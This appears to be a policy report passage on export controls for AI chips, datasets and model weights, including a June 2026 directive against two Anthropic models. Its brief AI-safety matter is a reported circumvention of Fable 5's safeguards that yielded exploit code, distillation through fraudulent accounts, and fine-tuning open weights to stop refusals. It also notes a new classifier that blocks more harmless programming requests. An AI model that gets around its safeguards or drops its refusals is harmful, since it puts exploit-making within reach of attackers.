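**Data centres.** BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) leaves most of the 2009 opinion in place and controls the chips that go into the data centre. The licence requirement is triggered by a "significant volume" of computing power, defined as a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000 across all chips serving companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s, which have a TPP of 15,824 each, or about 330 B200s.

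DeepSeek reported that the full training of V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A Chinese company with 758 of these chips could repeat it in about five months. The threshold therefore still allows a company to train a model that is respectable by the standards of late 2024, but the leading developers now train on clusters more than a hundred times as large. As algorithms improve, a company will be able to do more below a fixed threshold each year. Officials may therefore come under pressure to lower the threshold, whereas in the 1990s they had to keep raising the MTOPS limit to exempt ordinary computers.

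The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster define linked centres as those networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A customer could presumably rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected centres without triggering the rule. The customer would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips could not exchange results quickly. Inference is far easier to divide, so the customer could still run a finished model for many users, and the rule probably limits inference less than training.

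The control also applies if a data centre changes its customers. An operator that installed chips for a European bank needs a licence before it lets a Chinese AI company use them, even if it had no part in the original export. It needs the licence even if the chips are inside a foreign-made server. BIS reviews applications case by case, so officials can approve large rentals.

**Recommender systems.** No licence is needed for commercial systems of the kind that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Large Chinese internet companies run such systems outside China, and without the exception they would have to move them or apply for licences. But the same chips can also train language models, so an operator would have to monitor what its customers run, as well as who they are, to be sure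 that the exception still applied.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion, meaning that chips will be passed on to a forbidden user, higher than normal there. American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The new rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have placed limits on all five countries, but revives a small part of it.

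The commerce secretary can add more countries to the list. BIS also threatens import restrictions or a lower status in the American control system for governments that tolerate evasion. Suppliers reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. The rule requires only a licence, but suppliers that don't know who a customer's customers are may prefer to ship nothing.

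The rule leaves foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to rebut the presumption that an advanced chip belongs in the upper tier of 3A090. The change affects chips whose designer, or the designer's parent company, is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. These countries now include the five new ones. The change makes it harder for a Chinese designer to reach a factory in Taiwan by setting up an office in Singapore, but it also makes it harder for a legitimate Singaporean start-up to use that factory.

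Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". On 5 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, gave the deadline as 17 February 2027. It gave 21 December 2026 as the last day for completing shipments already on their way. Because the threat concerns chips that an operator may want later, BIS has more influence over a growing data-centre company than over one that has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may change the rule in response.

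The new licence requirement applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it does not cover data centres inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build one there and use it from China. Congress could close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access directly instead of through chip shipments. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the House had passed it.

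## Do existing export lists cover datasets, algorithms and models?

Datasets and trained models are files, so unlike chips they have no processing speed or silicon area that officials can compare with a limit. Export lists cover some files, but usually only because they are connected to a listed machine or weapon. SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann finds that the international standards are open to interpretation on AI, and that many governments are unsure how to apply them.

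### Software and technology on a list of machines

Dual-use lists classify goods by type, with subcategories for software and technology under each type. In American entry numbers, A stands for equipment, D for software and E for technology, so 3A090 covers chips and 3D991 covers software for electronics. Wassenaar's Munitions List has one entry for all military software and another for all military technology.

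Software needs an export licence if a list entry describes its technical features, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item.

"Technology" in this legal sense means information. Wassenaar's definition includes expert help and technical data such as blueprints, formulae, tables and models. The drafters presumably meant engineering models, but SIPRI thinks the wording could also cover AI algorithms, training data and trained models. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for the performance that puts an item on the list. If a list covers infrared cameras above a certain resolution, instructions for reaching that resolution are required technology, but instructions for assembling the case are not, even though the factory needs both.

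The usual exemptions for public material and basic research apply, and software that anyone can buy in a shop is generally exempt too.

Model weights do not fit neatly into the categories of software or technology. They are numbers that a program uses, rather than a sequence of instructions. According to Morrison Foerster, the short-lived American entry for weights was 4E091, so American officials had classed them as technology. A government that classed them as software would ask whether they were specially designed or modified for a listed item, and might reach a different answer.

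### Four files from one drone project

The table applies the tests to four files that the arms maker in the earlier example might send abroad. The company wants a drone to find and follow armoured vehicles, and we assume that the drone's targeting system is on its government's military list.

| File | How it fares under the tests | Is a licence likely? |
|---|---|---|
| General learning algorithm | It works as well for tumours as for tanks, and is usually public | No |
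| General image dataset | It has no particular link to a listed item, and is often public | No |
| Labelled dataset of military vehicles | It may be technology required for the targeting system | Uncertain; more likely if the company made it for the weapon |
| Model trained on that dataset for the drone | It is software specially designed for a weapon, or technology required for one | Yes |

A catch-all control could still apply to the first two files if the exporter knew they were for a weapons programme or an embargoed army.

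The answers differ because, as SIPRI explains, raw data is of little use by itself. Developers have to select it, label it and often add to it, and their choices increasingly reflect what they want the model to do. An official can look for signs of that purpose in the data. For example, infrared images taken from above, with labels marking where a tank's armour is thinnest, would be hard to explain as data for a civilian model.

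The dataset of military vehicles is the hardest case. A news organisation might label tanks in published photographs to help it check footage from a war. The same labels would help a weapons designer, who could probably manage without them. One authority might decide that the dataset isn't "required" for any weapon, while another might give more weight to what a buyer could do with it. SIPRI reports that states already differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed".

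Governments also lack a shared view of which military uses of AI are unacceptable. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons give officials clear grounds for refusing a licence. For conventional weapons, the Geneva Conventions and the Arms Trade Treaty require officials to consider the risk of serious abuses but contain no rule on, for example, software that selects targets. Two governments could therefore agree that a model needs a licence but disagree about whether to grant it.

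A buyer may also be able to do the sensitive work itself. The law journal article *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) gives the example of a model that recognises harmless flying objects and is then retrained on different data to recognise incoming missiles. The original model would probably need no licence, and although the retrained one might, it would already be in the buyer's country.

### The American control on geospatial software

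Governments can avoid some of these arguments by listing a program directly. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) did this for software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial images. From 6 January 2020, exporters needed a licence to send it anywhere except Canada. The entry, 0D521, applied only to software with all of these features:

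- a graphical interface in which the user marks examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house;
- a step that adjusts the examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation;
- the training of a deep convolutional neural network, a common design for image recognition, on those examples;
- the use of the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

The description is so narrow that a developer could apparently avoid it by leaving out the graphical interface, much as Nvidia avoided the first chip rule by slowing the links between its chips. It also names only one kind of neural network, and many image-recognition systems now use another kind, the transformer. The entry covered the training tool but not the images or the finished model.

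Even so, the control drew a backlash from companies that feared it would affect a much wider range of AI products, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Again Renews Temporary Export Control Classification on AI Software* (2022).

BIS had used a temporary category, in which a control lasts one year and BIS can extend it twice if the United States proposes the same control to the relevant supplier group, in this case Wassenaar. According to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), Wassenaar did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. BIS extended the control until 6 January 2023 so that it could try again in 2022. Russia, which could block any new entry, invaded Ukraine that year.

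The control appears to have lapsed on schedule. BIS has to publish any further extension, but CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the list checked in June 2026, shows no extension beyond 2023. Without one, the software falls into EAR99, the category for unlisted goods. The software is still in the table, but that doesn't show the control is in force, since the table also includes an epoxy whose date passed in 2016. The first American control aimed at a particular kind of AI software probably lasted three years, and no supplier group is known to have adopted it.

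### Forty days without chip design updates

Software controls can have more effect if the user depends on the supplier after the sale. In late May 2025 BIS told Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three main suppliers of chip design software, that they needed a licence to supply it to China. The companies held more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

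BIS was able to require licences without a new list entry by sending each company an "is informed" letter, which binds only the company that receives it. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) notes that such letters traditionally named particular customers. The letter to Cadence covered everyone in China, on the grounds that the software might reach a military user.

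Copies of the chip-design software already installed in China were unaffected, but the companies could not provide updates, patches or other services. Chip designers need these because the software has to keep up with changes in how factories make chips. The encryption program PGP worked without further support from its author, so the American government had no similar control over people who already had a copy.

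BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, 40 days after the date of Cadence's letter. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) links this to an agreement in which China would ease its own controls on critical minerals. Caixin Global's *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025) dates the Chinese government's statement on the deal to 27 June. Nothing suggests that the risk of military use had changed in those weeks, and whatever BIS's original motive, the US ended up trading access to the software for access to minerals.

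The forty-day halt was too short to show whether it set back Chinese chip design, but the suppliers did lose some business. In September 2025 Synopsys's chief executive said that deals for ready-made circuit designs had not come through, largely because of the disruption in China and problems at a major foundry customer, according to Reuters. The company's shares fell by nearly 18.5%. Synopsys (2026) reported that this part of the business was growing again by the following summer, although the comparison was with the weak quarter of 2025.

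### Controls on personal data

The United States also restricts some datasets directly, through a Justice Department rule separate from the BIS lists. The department's *Data Security* describes the programme, which took effect on 8 April 2025, as "effectively export controls". The programme prohibits or restricts deals that would give certain countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. The countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, according to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a medical campus's guide for researchers. One of the department's reasons is that foreign adversaries could use the data to develop AI and military capabilities.

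The rule covers genetic, biometric, health, financial and location data, and some personal identifiers, once a dataset is large enough. The threshold is more than 100 people for human genomes and more than 10,000 for health records. Removing the names does not exempt a dataset. The restrictions apply to access, so a deal that lets a Chinese company read the records on an American server can break the rule even if no copy leaves the country.

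But the rule covers data based on whom it describes, not what a model could learn from it. It would not cover the dataset of military vehicles. It would also not cover a database of virus sequences, because the genetic categories include only human data. Unpublished data on how to make a listed virus might count as controlled technology under the existing biological lists, but biologists publish much of their sequence data, and published data is generally exempt.

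*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) goes beyond personal data and calls on the government to use existing law to stop American firms selling training data to Chinese AI developers. Companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor build specialised datasets for AI labs, and Dagher complains that policymakers "completely ignore" them. A private dataset would not qualify for the public-domain exemption. But if it taught general skills, it would probably fail the "required" test, and BIS would need a new entry or more letters like those to the chip design companies to control it.

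Letters might work for a while, because a few large suppliers are easy to find and developers want new data for each generation of models. But buyers can keep using a dataset they already have without updates from the supplier, and Chinese developers could hire their own experts to write and label the next one. China is also extending its controls in this area. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that in October 2026 China's commerce ministry announced advance registration for exports of products in fields including AI and biotechnology.

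### Exports that nobody sees

Customs officers do not see file transfers, and some exports do not cross a border. The deemed export rule applied to the geospatial software, so Wilson Sonsini's *Artificial Intelligence Software Controlled for Export Including to Foreign National Employees* warned companies that they needed a licence before showing the source code to any foreign employee who was not Canadian. Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence* alerted staff at the national laboratory to the new control.

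Authorities therefore depend on exporters to monitor their own compliance. SIPRI says this requires exporters to know the rules and carefully control who can open which files. The Justice Department has gone further by requiring audits of some data transactions and reports on prohibited deals that a company has rejected. Investigators can check these records, but a company that doesn't know the rule applies to it will not keep them.

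SIPRI suggests that governments publish guidance on when a dataset or model is "required" or "specially designed". This would take few resources, and a government could do it without waiting for Wassenaar members to agree. Governments could also say which uses, such as fully autonomous weapons, should trigger a licence requirement or especially strict review. That would help exporters, although the states that disagree about autonomous weapons in Geneva would probably list different uses.

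Another suggestion is to add sensitive technologies such as facial recognition to the Wassenaar or European Union lists, with technical limits that also help classify the data and models behind them. This would give exporters a clearer test, but the geospatial entry shows how slow Wassenaar can be and how quickly a technical description can become outdated. A broad entry would also cover ordinary commercial products. SIPRI accepts that controlling every widely useful dataset and model would seriously disrupt AI research and trade.

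The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires American officials to weigh whether other countries are developing a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why the government has imposed so few. Cremean compares AI with ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser farmers use everywhere that can also be made into bombs.

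SIPRI also proposes extending military end-use controls to more high-risk countries and customers. A government could then restrict exports of a general-purpose model to them without adding it to a control list, and leave most other sales alone. Exporters would still have to find out who the customer was and what the model was for, but a developer who puts a model on a public website has no specific customer to ask.

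## What happened when governments controlled AI models directly?

Until 2025, no entry on the American export list covered the weights of a general-purpose AI model. The Biden administration added one in January of that year, but the government never enforced it. In June 2026 the Trump administration directly ordered a single company to keep two models from foreigners anywhere in the world.

### The limit of 10²⁶ operations

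The list entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. All open-weight models were exempt, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights the model uses at each step, multiplied by the number of word fragments it learns from. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights at each step and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the 10²⁶ limit. A developer with 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would need almost ten months to reach that limit.

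Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the control reached beyond American companies to weights trained abroad on controlled chips, including versions later compressed or trained further. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could receive the weights without a licence. To keep a copy in most other countries, they had to store it in a facility that met American security standards. The rule also directed cloud companies to treat it as suspicious if a customer from outside this group of countries wanted to train a model above the limit, and to ask whether the customer planned to export the result.

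None of this took effect in practice before BIS deleted the entry in November 2026.

Training compute has some advantages as a threshold, because a developer can calculate it before the model is finished and officials don't have to agree on a test of what the model can do. Among models built with similar methods, those trained with more compute are usually more capable. But methods change quickly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were ahead of every other public model when they came out. Kaplan added that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high, so officials would have had to rely on the company's own figures. A company has an interest in reporting a low number if a high one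 means it needs a licence.

Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions. A commenter on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded the limit. If so, 4E091 would have covered the two models that alarmed the government in June 2026 but missed several others that were nearly as good.

Compute also does not indicate how a developer has released a model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse. It makes sense for a control on weights to treat them alike, because anyone who obtained the weights could run them without the safeguards. But the safeguards matter a great deal for a control on who may use the model over the internet.

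Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss would reflect improvements in methods that a count of operations does not. But Kaplan notes that it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become much better at hacking without any change in its pretraining loss.

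### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring a licence to send either model abroad or release it to any foreign national, including those in the United States. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for all users, including Americans.

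Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the workaround made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow technique that exposed a few minor flaws, all already known.

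Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, and that all eight of the other models Anthropic later tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the directive ran into the problem of foreign availability, because it withheld something that foreign users could already get from a Chinese supplier. But Anthropic chose and ran the tests while it was trying to get its product back on sale. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

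On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with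 it on the release of future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. On the same day, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, a comparison that is hard to reconcile with returning one of them to general sale.

An 18-day halt can have done little to keep hacking ability from foreign armies, but it gave the government more say over what Anthropic releases. The government got something similar from OpenAI without an export control, by asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The directive was also quick to issue because few people had to approve it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and were not legally required to.

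Customers in allied countries lost the models too. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that these customers had no warning and no remedy under their contracts.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, as it had with the chip design companies in 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as fairly routine but calls the breadth of this one, which covered a Canadian nurse as well as a Russian spy, unprecedented.

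The letter cited two legal provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One covers military intelligence users from a fixed group of countries, so it is an odd basis for an order that applies to all foreigners. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert quoted in the Reuters report said Commerce had never used that power before.

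A bigger difficulty is that very little crosses the border when someone abroad uses Fable. The user sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but never receives the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things that the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, since they are the technology itself. But a control on them would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to fix the safeguards.
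- **Dangerous answers.** Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool. To justify a ban on all foreign use, though, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate.
- **Any use of the model.** This matches Anthropic's description of the order, but Rozenshtein finds it far from clear that remote use counts as an export.

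Harvard Law Review's essay is more sceptical. It argues that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology to a foreign person, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone was not a release. It also rejects the argument about dangerous answers, because the letter named the two models but no particular output.

The government's own conduct supports the sceptics. The House of Representatives would have had little need to pass the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 if the law already covered remote use. BIS's November rule on rented chips also regulates shipments rather than remote use. Commerce would probably have a stronger legal case if it only stopped Anthropic from copying the weights to a server abroad.

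According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but Commerce soon withdrew it, so the courts had little time to rule on it. The firm warns that if BIS can regulate remote access under existing law, its authority could extend to many other cloud services that have never needed a licence.

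### Weights that anyone can download

Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours and add a new safeguard for every user less than three weeks later because the model ran on servers that the company or its partners controlled. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded the weights. They can run the model without any external filter and train it further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

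Entry 4E091 avoided this problem by exempting open weights. As a result, an American developer would have needed a licence to send a powerful closed model to one company in India, but could have published the same weights worldwide without one.

How much this matters depends on how good open-weight models are. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of a July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, a model Moonshot was about to publish, by the British and American government institutes that test AI models. On a test of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, the best closed models ran code of their own choosing about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and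 the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison measured ability, not what an ordinary customer could do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal may find an open model that succeeds once in ten tries more useful than a better one that refuses.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Data Insights* in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If that gap persists, a perfectly enforced control on closed models would keep a given level of hacking ability from becoming widely available for about half a year. That could be enough time for software companies to fix many of the flaws that closed models find, provided the companies have access to those models. The June directive briefly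 cut off access to Mythos 5 for the organisations doing this work.

Chips still limit what someone can do with open weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1,400 gigabytes even when each is compressed to four bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy of the model takes 18 of them. A government or a well-funded criminal group could easily get that many, but few could get enough for thousands of copies.

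### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can also acquire some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Training a smaller model on a larger model's answers can work well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which were worked answers from DeepSeek's large R1 model. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion weights, then solved 72.6% of the problems from an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek also gave the same starting model extensive reinforcement learning instead, so that it learned from its own attempts, and that version solved 47%.

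Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks its terms of service. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic competes with these companies and has campaigned for tighter chip controls, and outsiders can't see the account records behind its accusation. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show how much the Chinese models gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used for its own small models, so they can hardly explain much of its progress, but MiniMax's 13 million could have made a real difference.

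Distillation also has limits. The developer needs a good model to start with and enough chips to train it, and the new model learns only from answers to the questions someone thought to ask. Distillation is therefore better for catching up with a leader than for overtaking one. Still, it weakens the case for guarding weights alone, because a company could protect its weights perfectly and still lose part of its lead by letting customers use its model.

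Anthropic says it looks for patterns of use that suggest distillation, checks some kinds of account more strictly and shares warning signs with other AI companies. It is also working on ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers, which is difficult because clear and complete answers are useful for both purposes. Some developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, which gives copiers less to learn from but also makes it harder for honest users to check the answer.

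Commerce might also cite distillation to argue that using a model amounts to receiving it, since a determined user can copy its abilities. The Harvard Law Review answers that programmers can also, with great effort, reconstruct source code from object code, and the deemed export rule still exempts object code. That comparison looks weaker if distillation is now practical on the scale Anthropic describes. But most users don't intend to copy the model, so the argument would at best justify limits on bulk use or on particular customers.

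### China's list of technologies

China has controlled some AI algorithms for longer than the United States has controlled advanced AI chips. In August 2020 the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business. China responded by adding technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's permission to sell the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. The control gave Beijing a say in the negotiations, although the technology had no obvious connection with weapons.

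On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry published a much broader draft covering 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese company could apparently serve a customer in Brazil from a data centre in China without a licence, but might need one to install the same model in Brazil.

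Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers is exempt. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The advance registration the ministry announced the same month applies until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

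| | American entry 4E091 (2025) | American directive (June 2026) | Chinese draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Closed weights that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 23 AI technologies |
| Use over the internet | Not restricted | Restricted for all foreigners | Not restricted |
| Open weights | Exempt | Does not apply, since both models are closed | Exempt if already public; simplified licence for new releases |
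| What happened | Never enforced, then deleted | Lifted after 18 days | Not yet final, but exporters must register |

The June directive and the Chinese draft treat remote use in opposite ways. American officials worried about what a foreign user could do with the model, so the location of the weights didn't matter to them. The Chinese draft seems aimed more at keeping the technology, and the skills needed to build it, inside China. Foreign customers who use a Chinese model over the internet bring in revenue and remain dependent on a Chinese supplier.

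The simplified licence for open-source releases may be the most important part of the draft. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, and a government can stop weights from spreading only before their release. If the ministry approves nearly every application, little will change for people who download Chinese models, but Beijing could still hold back a particular model, a power Washington has never had over open weights.

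## How much computing power have the controls kept from China?

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models even though the United States restricts their supply of AI chips. Either the controls have withheld little computing power, or developers can do without much of it. Researchers have tried to find out which by counting the chips China makes and those it gets from abroad, and by comparing Chinese models with American ones.

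Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip that calculates half as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as half of one. The unit doesn't account for memory speed or software, so it undervalues chips like the H20.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. In a 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated how much memory the company could get from each source, how many Ascend chips that memory would supply, and how fast the chips would be. It concluded that Huawei would produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia would ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would therefore provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the study's range.

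Nvidia isn't the only American supplier. Shipments of the chips that Broadcom makes for Google reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year.

Only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips would use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China. Another 430,000 would use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025, and 80,000 would use HBM smuggled in 2026. The remaining 750,000 would use a slower kind of memory instead.

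Epoch AI then estimated that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Measured by memory speed, its share would be about 3%. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it can buy at home, the 1% share would rise to only 11%. That would cost more than $40 billion, which the study calls implausible. Even if China expanded its HBM production eighteenfold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

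Two earlier estimates appear in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, and *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations.

| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone | Not given |
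| McGuire, December 2025, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, December 2025, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

McGuire considered 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 a very aggressive assumption, but Epoch AI later estimated the same number. This misjudgment makes little difference to the conclusion, because Huawei's share stays in the low single digits either way. The matching figures are weaker confirmation than they seem, however, because Epoch AI took its forecasts of memory production from SemiAnalysis.

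Patel and colleagues also predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026. Epoch AI's figure is higher mainly because Huawei designed a version of its new chip that needs no HBM. This version has half the memory speed of its predecessor and suits only the part of inference that processes the user's prompt, not the part that generates the answer.

### Why memory is the tightest limit

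China can make far more processors than it can supply with HBM. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip factory, could make millions of Ascend processors a year with less than half of its advanced capacity. They expected CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, and each Huawei 910C chip takes eight stacks. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million of these chips in 2026 if HBM had not been scarce.

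CXMT already makes ordinary memory in large quantities. To make HBM, it has to stack several memory chips and connect them with tiny vertical wires, and it is still learning to do this without spoiling too many stacks.

Foreign HBM hid the shortage for about two years. China had accumulated 13 million stacks by the end of 2024, and Samsung delivered 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the American control and its enforcement. Those 7 million were enough for about 875,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, more than the company made in 2025. BIS had feared this kind of stockpiling in 2023, and a month's notice was long enough to allow it.

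Many of the processors were made abroad too. TSMC made more than 2.9 million of them before it emerged that they were going to Huawei, so figures for Chinese production in 2024 and 2025 overstate what China could have made by itself.

The Chinese government seems to share this view of the bottleneck. According to Patel and colleagues, it asked Washington in the 2025 trade talks to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on TSMC's services or on the machines that print circuits.

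HBM may not remain the tightest limit for long. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from domestic supply, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from about 3 times to 9 times, because TSMC can fit twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area and Nvidia is putting more silicon into each chip. The older controls on chipmaking machines would then matter more than the newer one on memory.

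### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up all the chips available to Chinese companies, at home and abroad, until about the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
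| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

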